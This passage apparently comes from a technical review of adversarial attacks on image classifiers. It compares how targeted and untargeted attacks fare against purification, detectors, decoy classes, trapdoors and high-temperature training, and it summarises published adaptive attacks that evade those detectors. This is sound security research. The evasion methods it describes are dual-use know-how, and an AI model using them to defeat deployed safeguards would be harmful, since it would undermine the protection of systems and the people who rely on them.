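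Random image distortions helped an untargeted attack but hindered a targeted one. The runner-up in both attack tracks randomly rotated, scaled and otherwise distorted the image while computing its untargeted attack, so that the result would work on unfamiliar models. In the targeted version, the same distortions severely reduced success, even on models the team had full access to, and the classifier typically gave some other wrong answer. The attacker applied these distortions, not a defender, but the outcome resembles the toy example, where a small shift turns "truck" into "dog".

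In 2017 a defence could score well against transferred targeted attacks without doing anything. Later attacks have made that less likely. The attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) needs no copy of the victim model and none of its training data. It uses CLIP, a public model that matches images with captions, and the names of the victim's classes. The attack searches for a single pattern to add to every image. It adjusts the pattern until the change this causes in CLIP's internal representation of the image matches the difference between the captions for the target class and the image's own class, and not the differences for the remaining classes.

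With a budget of 32/255, the pattern produced the chosen class on 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images on average, and on about 70% of ImageNet images across seven network families. That budget is four times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the changes are mostly visible. At 16/255, the CIFAR-10 rate was still 71.1%.

Without random distortions, this attack's target success on an ImageNet residual network dropped from 77.6% to 2.4%. This is the opposite of the 2017 finding, perhaps because Xu and colleagues optimise one pattern over 5,000 steps and many images, while the competition allowed about five seconds per image. Either way, the 2017 failure was a limit of that attack, not of targeted attacks in general.

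Xu and colleagues used the same attack to better test whether untargeted training also protects against targeted attacks. They ran it on 13 CIFAR-10 defences from RobustBench, all of which build on adversarial training with untargeted examples at 8/255. The attack's targeted success rate fell to between 14.7% and 30.4%, and the models classified 56% to 64% of the attacked images correctly. This is real protection against targeted attacks, since the models had never trained against a chosen class. However, the test was lenient because the attacker had no access to the models' gradients.

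### Purification

Xu and colleagues also tested three defences that work when the image arrives, without retraining the classifier. DiffPure is the diffusion method described above. TPAP applies a single FGSM step to the incoming image to counter the attack. IG-Defense changes the activity of important neurons inside the network instead of cleaning the image. The table gives each measure before and after the defence.

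| Defence | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Target success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 93.9% → 87.5% | 1.1% → 40.2% | 98.5% → 48.8% |
| TPAP | CIFAR-10 | 93.0% → 79.5% | 1.2% → 23.2% | 97.9% → 49.0% |
| IG-Defense | CIFAR-10 | 93.0% → 85.5% | 1.2% → 60.2% | 97.9% → 23.1% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 71.1% → 64.8% | 5.8% → 27.4% | 79.1% → 18.7% |
| TPAP | ImageNet | 69.8% → 32.4% | 7.5% → 5.2% | 70.6% → 0.6% |
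| IG-Defense | ImageNet | 76.2% → 52.3% | 5.1% → 31.3% | 83.4% → 11.2% |

On ImageNet, TPAP had the lowest target success rate of the three, close to zero, but also the lowest accuracy, slightly below that with no defence. About 94% of the images were assigned to a wrong class other than the target. DiffPure recovered some correct answers, but more than half of the attacked images still went to a class that was neither the true one nor the target.

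The attack was targeted, but any misclassification it causes also counts as an untargeted success. The accuracy column therefore gives an upper bound on each defence's accuracy against the best untargeted attack with the same budget and images. For DiffPure on ImageNet, this bound is 27.4%. Its actual accuracy against the best untargeted attack is probably well below that, because the targeted attack used one fixed pattern for all images and did not account for the purifier.

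## Detectors that measure how easily an image moves to another class

Purification alters every incoming image to try to restore the right answer. Some detectors alter the image only to measure how the classifier reacts, and reject it if the reaction is unusual for a natural image. A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial images it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of natural images it rejects. A detector that rejected 20% of all images at random would have a rate of 20% for both, so a detector is useful only if its detection rate is well above its false positive rate.

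### Three tests on each image

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) builds a detector on two seemingly contradictory properties of natural photographs. Random noise rarely changes the classifier's answer, yet a gradient attack can change it with a tiny alteration. Both hold because an image has so many pixels. A natural image lies close to the boundary with almost any other class, but very few directions lead there. The gradient points in one of those directions, and random noise hardly ever does.

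The detector measures both properties with three tests:

1. **Noise test.** Add random noise to the image and sum the absolute changes in the class probabilities.
2. **Targeted-step test.** Draw a random target class and count the PGD steps needed to make the classifier output it.
3. **Untargeted-step test.** Count the PGD steps needed to make the classifier output any other class.

The detector rejects the image if any of the three numbers exceeds its threshold. The defender runs these PGD steps on an image that an attacker may already have altered, so "targeted" and "untargeted" here describe the defender's measurement rather than the attacker's goal.

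An attacker who ignores the detector usually leaves the image near a boundary, where noise easily changes the classifier's output, so the image fails the noise test. An attacker who knows about the noise test can look for an image that withstands noise, but this tends to push the image deep into the target class, so that moving it to another random class takes many steps. In Yu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the images' reaction to noise fell into the range for natural images after about 100 steps of such an attack. At almost the same point, the number of steps needed to move them to a random class began to rise above its natural range.

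### Just over the boundary or deep inside a class

The two-pixel cat example shows the difference. Let an image's depth be the smallest further change per pixel that alters the classifier's answer. Suppose a simplified detector rejects images with a depth below 0.3, because noise could change the classifier's answer, and those with a depth above 1, because they are too hard to move to another class.

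| Image | Change | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Answer | Depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | (0, 0) | 6, 3, 0 | cat | 0.5 | accepted |
| Just over the boundary | (−0.6, +0.6) | 4.8, 5.4, −0.6 | dog | 0.1 | rejected by the noise test |
| In between | (−1, +1) | 4, 7, −1 | dog | 0.5 | accepted |
| Deep inside "dog" | (−1.8, +1.8) | 2.4, 10.2, −1.8 | dog | 1.3 | rejected by the distance test |

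Any of the three altered images could come from an untargeted attack or from one targeting "dog". How far an image lies past the class boundary depends mainly on when the attack stops. An attack that searches for the smallest change stops just over the boundary, while PGD continues until it reaches its limit on steps or on the size of the change.

The attack's goal has a less direct effect. The earlier change of (+1.8, +1), which makes the classifier answer "truck", moves the image as far from the original as the deepest change in the table does. Yet a further change of only 0.08 per pixel switches the answer to "dog". A targeted attack can therefore move an image far from the original and still leave it close to a boundary.

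The detector can miss an adversarial image that lies exactly as deep inside its class as a natural image does. Yu and colleagues argued that even an attacker who knows the detector would have great difficulty finding such images for a real network.

### Detection rates for both goals

To check this, they designed an attack to fool the classifier and pass all three tests at once. It could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 25/255, which often left visible distortion. The table gives detection rates on ImageNet for the targeted version with a cross-entropy loss, at thresholds that reject 20% of natural images.

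| Tests used | Attack step size 0.01 | Step size 0.03 | Step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 58.5% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Targeted steps only | 20.5% | 64.9% | 72.4% |
| Untargeted steps only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All three | 49.4% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

As the attack gets better at passing the noise test, it gets worse at passing the targeted-step test. The lowest detection rate that Yu and colleagues report for the combined detector is 49.0%, or 26.4% at a false positive rate of 10%. They advise against using the detector on CIFAR-10, where images are smaller and lie further from the boundaries, and the classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise.

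They focus on targeted attacks and say their approach extends easily to untargeted ones. Their supplement gives results for both, using cross-entropy and the margin loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The ranges below cover the three step sizes.

| Attacker's goal | Loss | Detected at 20% false positives | Detected at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random target | cross-entropy | 49.0% to 61.2% | 26.4% to 37.8% |
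| Random target | margin | 68.8% to 80.9% | 48.2% to 60.1% |
| Any wrong class | cross-entropy | 99.4% to 99.7% | 98.7% to 99.5% |
| Any wrong class | margin | 53.8% to 57.6% | 34.2% to 39.5% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the detector still works against untargeted attacks, because its lowest detection rate against them, 53.8%, is above 49.0%. That comparison doesn't show how much the effect of dropping the target depends on the loss. Dropping it lowered detection by 15 to 23 points with the margin loss but raised it by 38 to 51 points with cross-entropy.

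The 53.8% also can't be the true worst case, because an attacker who accepts any wrong answer can run the targeted attack, which the detector caught only 49.0% of the time. The near-perfect detection of untargeted cross-entropy attacks therefore reflects the attack's weakness more than the detector's strength. The untargeted attack probably made the classifier too confident, and very confident images are easier to catch with noise. The targeted attack tries to avoid this by aiming for the image's original probabilities with those of the true and target classes swapped, but an untargeted attack has no target class to swap.

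### What the untargeted-step test measured

The untargeted-step test caught almost none of the targeted cross-entropy attacks at a threshold that rejected 20% of natural images. This is far below the 20% expected by chance, so these adversarial images were easier to move to another class than natural ones. The running times are consistent with this, as the test took an average of 4.5 seconds on a natural ImageNet image and 0.14 seconds on an adversarial one. Yu and colleagues nevertheless call the test crucial against untargeted attacks. It may be, but they report results against those attacks only for the three tests combined.

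Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a fault that helps explain this. The detector's version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of only its sign, so its untargeted steps became tiny whenever the classifier was confident, as it often is on natural photographs. PGD could then need many steps to reach even a nearby boundary, so the step count partly measured confidence instead of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the usual version of PGD.

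They also showed that the detector's central assumption was wrong. They found adversarial images within the original budget that withstood noise and still lay close to a boundary, like the in-between image in the toy example. The attack worked on nearly every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image they tried, and the detector rejected none of the resulting images.

Tramèr and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, as is usual when testing a defence. Their result rules out protection against untargeted attacks, but doesn't establish how often an attacker who needs one particular class could pass the same tests. The best published figure for that case is still the 49.0%. It comes from an attack that had to balance four competing terms in its loss, an approach Tramèr and colleagues considered unlikely to work well.

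Other detectors use the opposite rule and reject images that are too easy to move. *Attack as Defense* (2021) counts the iterations an attack needs to change the answer, on the assumption that adversarial images need fewer. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) measures the size of the further change instead, and notes that methods of this kind tend to do better against stronger attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. This makes sense because their original attack looks for the smallest change, so it tends to stop near the boundary.

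Both rules can work, but they catch images at different depths within a class. The toy image just over the boundary is easier to move to another class than the natural one, while the image deep inside "dog" is harder to move. A detector that uses only one of these rules misses the other kind of image, whether or not the attacker had a target.

### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes a detector that compares the classifier's probabilities for an image with those for simplified copies. One copy has fewer colour levels, another has been median-filtered, and a third has had similar patches averaged together. If the probabilities for any copy differ too much from the original's, the detector rejects the image. Its false positive rate was 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and 8.3% on ImageNet. The attackers in the table below didn't know about the detector. The "next" class is the one that follows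 the true class in the dataset's numbering, so it is essentially arbitrary.

| Attack | Goal | Detected on CIFAR-10 | Detected on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | any wrong class | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Repeated gradient steps | any wrong class | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | any wrong class | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner's, three versions | next class | 98.1% to 100% | 91.5% to 98.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner's, three versions | least likely class | 100% | 100% |

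The detector seems much better at catching targeted attacks than untargeted ones, but the table doesn't include any algorithm in both forms, so the difference could come from the algorithms. The only fair comparison is between the two kinds of target. Attacks aimed at the least likely class were always at least as easy to detect as attacks aimed at the next class.

*Feature Squeezing* suggests that the gradient attacks escaped detection because they made larger changes, while squeezing removes only small ones. This fits FGSM but not the attack that repeats gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, the repeated-step attack escaped far more often than the version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that limits the largest change to any pixel, even though its own largest change was smaller, averaging 0.008 compared with 0.012 to 0.014.

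Detection can vary widely even among targeted attacks. Yu and colleagues ran targeted attacks with the margin loss against feature squeezing on ImageNet, again without adapting them to the detector. At a false positive rate of 5%, feature squeezing caught 30.4% of attacks with a budget of 0.03, but raising only the budget, to 0.1, cut this to 1.4%. Yu and colleagues say that their margin attack drives images much further past the boundary. With cross-entropy, the same increase lowered detection only from 66.9% to 57.2%. The original feature squeezing paper had reported detection rates of at least 91.5% for targeted attacks that kept their changes small, but it used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

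An experiment on MNIST compares goals fairly by using the same algorithm, designed to evade the detector, for each one. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class would do, 44% when aimed at the next class and 24% when aimed at the least likely one. Evading the detector was therefore harder with a target, just as fooling a classifier is. The added difficulty gave little protection on ImageNet, where feature squeezing caught almost none of the targeted attacks that Yu and colleagues adapted to it.

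### Score differences between pairs of classes

Feature squeezing considers only how much the probabilities change. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, also consider which class gains. They expect noise to undo part of an attack, so that the true class's logit rises relative to that of the wrong answer. If a is the classifier's answer and k is any other class, their detector computes

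D(a, k) = the average over random noise η of [ z_k(x + η) − z_a(x + η) ] − [ z_k(x) − z_a(x) ]

For some pairs of classes, noise shifts even natural images of one class towards the other. The detector therefore subtracts the average shift for each pair, divides by its standard deviation and compares the result with a threshold set for that pair. CIFAR-10 has 90 pairs, counting each order separately. The detector rejects the image if the result for any class exceeds its threshold. The class that exceeds its threshold by the most is a guess at the true one.

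The method uses pairs of classes, but the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's target because the method checks every class k. In tests with PGD, it caught 99.1% of adversarial images on the best CIFAR-10 network and at least 99.6% on five ImageNet networks, with false positive rates of 0.2% to 1.9%. Roth and colleagues don't separate targeted from untargeted attacks in these results.

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) ran ordinary targeted attacks at 8/255 on another CIFAR-10 network. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught 96% to 97% of them with enough noise, but only 38.2% at the lowest noise level they tried. The two studies used different networks and losses, but their similar detection rates are what one would expect from a test that treats all wrong classes alike.

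The test also works on adversarial images at different depths inside the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues split D into two parts. The first grows when noise often changes the classifier's answer, so it is high for an image just over the boundary. The second grows when the classifier is unusually confident, so it is high for an image that PGD has pushed to extreme confidence. Roth and colleagues found that PGD images were on average slightly further from the nearest boundary than natural ones (0.37 against 0.27 in Euclidean distance), so a rule that rejected easily moved images would have missed many of them.

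The test fails against images that resemble natural ones in both respects. Roth and colleagues had tried attacks that accounted for the noise, and the test still caught 71% to 81% of them. Hosseini and colleagues then adapted a targeted attack more closely to the test, and Tramèr and colleagues did the same with an untargeted attack. The test caught almost nothing in either case. Both its earlier high detection rates and this later failure held for targeted and untargeted attacks.

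### Moving the image towards every candidate class

Pesso, Bibas and Feder (2021), in *Utilizing Adversarial Targeted Attacks to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, use a similar measurement to classify images instead of rejecting them. For each class, their method takes one FGSM step from the incoming image towards that class and records the probability that an adversarially trained network then gives it. The method outputs the class with the highest recorded probability.

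They give two reasons why this can recover the true class. First, a strong attack may already have reached a local peak in the wrong class's probability, so a further step towards that class does not raise that probability. Second, the step may overshoot the small region where the model gives the wrong answer. The region of the true class is larger, so a crude step towards it is more likely to succeed.

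Both reasons depend on a curved probability surface. The method fails on the toy classifier, whose logits are linear. From the image just over the boundary, a step of 0.3 per pixel towards "dog" raises dog's probability to 92%, while a step towards "cat" raises cat's only to 77%.

On real networks, the gains were modest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest attack tried rose from 62.7% to 66.4%, and the attacks included one adapted to the method. On 100 ImageNet classes, it rose from 42.9% to 48.6% at a perturbation limit of 4/255, but no adapted attack was tested. An adapted attack was tested at 8/255, where accuracy rose from 16% to 19%, but on only 100 images.

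Pesso and colleagues tested the defence only against untargeted attacks, although the defence itself takes targeted steps. Nothing in the method favours one wrong class over another, so it should help against targeted attacks too. It might work less well when the target class is distant, because an attack that barely reaches its target within the budget won't have settled at a peak.

### Newer detectors, and recovering the label

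Papers on detectors still rarely report separate results for targeted and untargeted attacks. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) presents a detector called TRAIT and reports results by attack algorithm. On CIFAR-10 and the similar STL-10 dataset, TRAIT caught more than 97% of images from every attack tested while rejecting 1% of natural images. The attacks included FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, so these rates cover images at quite different depths inside the wrong class.

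*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) detects adversarial images by looking for inconsistencies between a network's layers. In its tests with adapted attacks, an attack succeeds only if the image is misclassified and also escapes detection. Any wrong class counts, so the tests measure how well the classifier and detector together resist untargeted attacks. Because the attacker has to defeat both, this is a better basis for judging protection than a detection rate for one algorithm.

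The attacker's goal matters more when a system has to recover the right answer. For example, a car that rejects an altered stop sign still has to know that it should stop. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) take an image that a detector has already flagged, attack it again until the classifier assigns it a different class, and treat that class as the true label.

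This works best if the true class is just across the nearest boundary, as it is for the toy image that an untargeted attack has barely turned into "dog". For the image aimed at "truck", the smallest change that alters the answer gives "dog", although the picture shows a cat. Morimoto and colleagues also expect difficulty with targeted attacks aimed at classes to which the model assigns a low probability, because these need larger changes, and with black-box attacks that end far from a boundary. But they report stable results across the attacks they tried, including targeted ones.

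## Defences that plant decoy classes or patterns

Morimoto and colleagues recover the true label by guessing which boundary an attack crossed. Two other defences try to determine in advance where the attack will end up. Target Training adds a decoy class for each real class and converts predictions of the decoy back to the real one. Trapdoors are hidden pixel patterns that draw an attack into leaving a recognisable trace inside the network. Both defences depend on the attacker's search heading towards the decoys that the designer planted.

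### An extra class at distance zero

Lindqvist (2020), in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, starts from the fact that many attacks minimise a sum of two terms, the size of the change and the loss on a wrong label. In Target Training, a network for K classes has 2K outputs. Every training batch contains each image twice, once with its true label i and once with a designated label, i + K. To classify an image, the defence adds the two probabilities in each pair:

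C(x) = the class i with the largest p_i + p_(i+K)

The same picture appears equally often with each label, so the training loss is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of one half. Real networks came close to this. One CIFAR-10 aeroplane got 0.405 for its own class and 0.583 for the designated one. An attack that counts the designated class as a wrong answer therefore needs to change the image very little, if at all, because an identical copy already has that label.

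A classifier with two classes, cat and dog, and a decoy for each has four outputs. Suppose that raising one pixel by r gives logits of 3 − 2r for cat, 2.8 − r for the decoy cat, 2r for dog and 2r − 0.2 for the decoy dog.

| Change r | Cat | Decoy cat | Dog | Decoy dog | Largest output | Answer after adding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 43% | 3% | 2% | cat | cat (95%) |
| 0.25 | 44% | 46% | 6% | 5% | decoy cat | cat (89%) |
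| 1 | 12% | 27% | 33% | 27% | dog | dog (61%) |

An untargeted attack, which accepts any output except "cat", stops just past r = 0.2, where the defence still outputs "cat". The real boundary with "dog" is at about r = 0.87. The decoy doesn't block the path to that boundary, so a targeted attack towards "dog" continues past the decoy.

Some attacks, such as PGD and the high-confidence setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack, don't look for the smallest change. Lindqvist defends against these by filling the designated classes with attacked images instead of plain copies, much as Levi and Kontorovich later did with their doubled classes. This requires the designer to know in advance which attack will be used.

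### Results against untargeted attacks

Lindqvist's 2021 paper gives the following accuracies under untargeted attack. The first three attacks minimise the change to the image, and the networks tested against them were trained on plain copies. For each of the other three attacks, the network was trained on images produced by that attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, Target Training | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, Target Training |
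|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's, Euclidean | 8.5% | 84.8% | 0.8% | 96.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner's, largest pixel change | 23.6% | 21.3% | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepFool | 8.6% | 86.6% | 2.8% | 94.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner's, high confidence | 7.9% | 76.4% | 0.8% | 95.7% |
| PGD | 10.9% | 7.1% | 90.7% | 57.9% |
| FGSM, budget 0.3 | 17.6% | 72.0% | 90.7% | 98.2% |

The high figures are close to the accuracy on clean images, which was 86.7% on CIFAR-10 for the network trained on plain copies. But PGD did more damage to the defended networks than to the undefended ones on both datasets. Lindqvist puts this down to the small size of the networks and expects larger ones to do better.

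The paper's adaptive test suggests another cause. In 2021, the network had a final layer that added the pairs of outputs. Lindqvist removed that layer, made adversarial images with the remaining 20-output network and tested them on the full one. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 7.1% to 76.3% under PGD, and from 21.3% to 84.2% under the version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that limits the largest pixel change. Network size can't explain these gaps, because only the attack differed.

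With the summing layer in place, moving from "cat" to "decoy cat" doesn't help the attack, so PGD must find a real error to succeed. Without the layer, the decoys count as wrong answers, and PGD can move to one without causing a real error. The test described as adaptive was therefore weaker than the ordinary one. The 2020 paper reported the same 76.3% and 84.2% for these two attacks, so its attacks probably ran on the 20 outputs as well.

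Removing the layer barely changed the results for DeepFool or the two Euclidean versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Lindqvist ran those three with one software library and the rest with another. If the first library read the logits from before the summing layer, its attacks would have pushed inputs toward the decoys in both tests. That would explain why the results matched, though neither paper checks it.

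Lindqvist also takes it as a good sign that accuracy under the Euclidean attack rose from 85.6% to 86.2% when the attack ran for 100,000 iterations instead of 1,000. A longer search should normally reduce accuracy at least as much as a shorter one. Here it probably did better at the wrong goal, finding an even smaller step to the decoy and so leaving the image closer to the original.

The 2020 paper reports that Target Training does slightly better than adversarial training against attacks that don't minimise the change to the image, but this comparison is of little use because the baseline was faulty. In the 2021 results, the adversarially trained network scored 76.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 76.2% under PGD and only 10.0% on PGD images made with an undefended network, which suggests gradient masking. Target Training scored 10.8% on the same PGD images from the undefended network.

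An attacker can also switch to an attack the designer didn't plan for. In the 2020 tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD images kept 12.8% accuracy under the Euclidean attack and 15.0% under DeepFool. One trained on high-confidence images kept 10.0% under PGD. Lindqvist suggests covering two kinds of attack by tripling the outputs, but gives no results.

### Aiming at a real wrong class

In 2020, Lindqvist listed targeted attacks among those that could defeat Target Training and excluded them from the threat model. The 2021 paper allows targeted attacks and tests the defence against them on CIFAR-10, using random targets.

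| Random-target attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Target Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's, Euclidean | 84.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's, largest pixel change | 72.7% | 50.1% | 69.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's, high confidence | 85.7% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| PGD | 44.9% | 34.5% | 21.4% |
| FGSM, budget 0.3 | 46.4% | 80.5% | 77.9% |

These tests can't show that Target Training protects a network. The two Euclidean attacks hardly affected the undefended network, which again suggests a fault in how Lindqvist ran them. PGD did work, and under it the network with Target Training was less than half as accurate as the undefended one. The defence helped against only one attack in the table, FGSM, and the defended network had trained on FGSM images.

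Neither paper includes a proper test for both kinds of attacker, which would add the pairs of outputs and run a strong attack towards each of the nine real wrong classes. The 7.1% under ordinary PGD shows that the CIFAR-10 network tested doesn't stop untargeted attacks, and the 21.4% gives no reason to expect better against targeted ones.

### A trapdoor for one label

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, use decoys to detect attacks, without trying to recover the true class. Their method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which someone corrupts the training data so that a secret pattern makes a network give a chosen answer. Here the defender plants the pattern, in three steps:

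1. Choose a label t to protect and a faint pattern Δ, such as a 6 × 6 square of random noise blended into a corner at 10% strength.
2. Train the network to classify clean images correctly and to answer t whenever an image contains Δ.
3. Record the trapdoor's signature, S_t, which is the average activity just before the softmax on images that contain Δ.

When an image arrives and the network answers t, the detector compares its internal activity g(x) with the signature and rejects it if

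cos(g(x), S_t) > φ_t

The cosine is close to 1 when the two patterns of activity point in the same direction. The threshold φ_t sets the false positive rate.

The pattern is a small change that makes the model answer t for almost any image. An attack that lowers the loss on t tends to find this change, and the result then resembles the signature. Shan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an image whose activity is close enough to the trapdoor's will very probably get the answer t. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every attack on t must use the trapdoor. The model's natural weaknesses remain, and only experiments can show how often attacks find them.

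One trapdoor protects only against attacks towards its own label. If a designer plants one for "truck", an attacker who wants a cat classified as a dog still follows the gradient towards "dog", and adding the truck pattern would hinder the attack. The detector wouldn't help, because it has no signature for "dog". If the attacker picks a target at random, a single trapdoor covers one of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, and one of 1,282 on the largest face-recognition dataset that Shan and colleagues tested.

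An untargeted attack might still use the pattern planted for the "truck" class if that pattern has made "truck" the easiest wrong answer. But an attacker who knows about the trapdoor can aim at any other wrong class, and the pattern doesn't help an attack on a photograph of a real truck, because "truck" is then the right answer.

### The cost of covering every label

Shan and colleagues protect every label by planting a separate pattern for each, made of five small squares at random positions. Clean accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point on the four datasets tested, and from 87.3% to 86.9% on CIFAR-10. Training took up to 50% longer on two of the datasets and needed no extra epochs on the others.

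The table compares detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%. For the single-label columns, Shan and colleagues protected one label at a time, attacked that label and averaged the results. Elastic Net is a variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Targeted attack | CIFAR-10, one label | CIFAR-10, all labels | Faces, one label | Faces, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's | 100% | 94.0% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
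| Elastic Net | 97.0% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FGSM | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 94.8% |

Keeping many signatures distinct from one another and from natural images is harder. In the first version of their paper, Shan and colleagues measured this separation on a different network for the face dataset. With one trapdoor, the average similarity to the signature was 0.06 for clean images and 0.44 for attacked ones. With 1,283 trapdoors, the averages rose to 0.76 and 0.90, narrowing the gap from 0.38 to 0.14. The lowest detection rate on that network fell from 97.9% to 87.0%. The final version reports better results with a larger network, but Shan and colleagues still suspect that trapdoors interfere with each other when there are many labels.

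All these rates are for targeted attacks, and Shan and colleagues report none for untargeted ones. With a trapdoor for every label, an untargeted attack must end at a protected label, so the detector should usually catch an ordinary one. But the attacker can choose among the labels. If a targeted attack escapes detection 6% of the time and the misses are independent, an attacker who tries all nine wrong labels on CIFAR-10 will get at least one image past the detector in 43% of cases. The misses may well cluster on the same images, which would lower that figure. The attacker would also need to know which image had escaped, and Shan and colleagues assume the detector is secret.

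Shan and colleagues' transfer tests also measured only targeted success. In these tests, an attacker removes the trapdoors, or somehow gets the original clean network, and uses the resulting network to build adversarial images. The detector caught only 7.4% of the images built on a traffic-sign network with its trapdoor removed. Shan and colleagues weren't worried, because at most 6.7% of the images from networks with trapdoors removed produced the chosen class on the protected network, and at most 3% of those from clean networks did. But targeted transfer rates can be low even between undefended networks, as teams in the 2017 competition found, so the images may have caused many other errors without being detected.

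### Carlini's break and the response

The first version of the paper included some adaptive attacks. A targeted attack that took very small steps could find natural weaknesses and miss the trapdoor, which cut detection on traffic signs to 80.8%. Planting the pattern in half of the training images instead of a tenth raised detection back to 93.6%. Detection was still 76.6% against an attacker who knew the trapdoor exactly and penalised similarity to its signature.

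Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, tried nearly the same penalty with far better results, but could not explain the difference. The penalty alone lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46 within the original perturbation budget of 8/255. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random natural one, so guessing gives 0.5.

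A second attack raised the classification loss whenever the image was classified correctly, moving only in directions that left the similarity to the signature unchanged to first order. Whenever the image was misclassified, the attack lowered the similarity instead. This reduced the AUC to 0.02, so the adversarial images looked less like the trapdoor than natural images did. At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector caught none of them. Carlini's update rules count any wrong class as success, so this result also provides the missing untargeted test.

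Keeping the trapdoor's signature secret didn't help, because attackers can estimate it. Ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoor, so an attacker can run them on many images and average the network's resulting activity. The better the trapdoor works against ordinary attacks, the more accurate this estimate should be.

Shan and colleagues added two of Carlini's attacks to the final version of their paper and accepted that these break the basic design. They then changed the defence to compare only a random sample of neurons, which the defender can keep changing, and to plant several trapdoors for each label. On MNIST, an attack that knew the signature escaped detection and succeeded almost 90% of the time against the basic defence. Sampling 5% of the neurons cut this to about 40%. The extra trapdoors helped little. They call these results preliminary, and a 40% success rate would still be high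 for a working defence.

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues then attacked a CIFAR-10 version of the defence that included the random choice of neurons. They used random targets and counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target class and the detector accepted the image. At a false positive rate of 5%, every attack succeeded, even with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255). When they set the detector to reject half of all natural images, 93% still succeeded. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

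Each of these successes also counts as an untargeted one. It is unclear whether the model that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked had several trapdoors per label, but extra trapdoors had helped little on MNIST. Trapdoors had caught ordinary targeted attacks very well, but they failed against both targeted and untargeted attacks once the attacker took the signature into account.

### Decoys in language models

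*Training with Honeypots* (2026) extends the idea from image classifiers to language models, using decoy answers that resemble a harmful reply but are meant to be of little practical use. A nonsensical decoy may be too far from a real harmful answer to attract an adaptive attack, while a detailed one may give the attacker something useful. Target Training and trapdoors avoid the risk of helping the attacker this way because they correct or reject the decoy answer before anyone can use it.

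## Defences that stop untargeted attacks but not targeted ones

Decoys are designed to mislead an attack, but a model can also mislead an untargeted attack by accident, through the scale of its logits. A targeted attack may then succeed where the untargeted one failed. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so adversarial images still exist for another untargeted attack to find. The model stops only a particular untargeted algorithm, usually PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

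These defences stop only untargeted attacks because the two kinds of attack follow different gradients. The untargeted gradient vanishes when the wrong classes all have tiny probabilities, and it mixes the directions towards those classes when their probabilities are similar. The targeted gradient still points clearly towards the target class.

### Training at a high temperature

Xuan and colleagues met this problem while studying the softmax temperature τ, which divides the logits:

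p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

A higher temperature (τ) makes the probabilities more even. They trained ordinary classifiers, without any adversarial images, at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then tested and attacked all of them at τ = 1. The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255.

| Training temperature | Clean | 20-step untargeted PGD | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
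|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At τ = 100, PGD lowered accuracy by less than one point, to 94.29%. This is far above any robust accuracy that adversarial training has achieved, so the figure is suspect. Carlini and Wagner's attack, with the same budget, cut accuracy to 37.32%. The images it found are misclassified regardless of the attacker's goal, so the true robust accuracy is at most 37.32%.

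The true accuracy under attack of the network trained at τ = 100 is probably much lower than Carlini and Wagner's attack indicates. On the network trained at τ = 10, their attack left 39.79% accuracy and PGD left 0.56%, so their attack failed to find existing adversarial images for at least 39% of the test set. The table gives no evidence that it searched any better at τ = 100.

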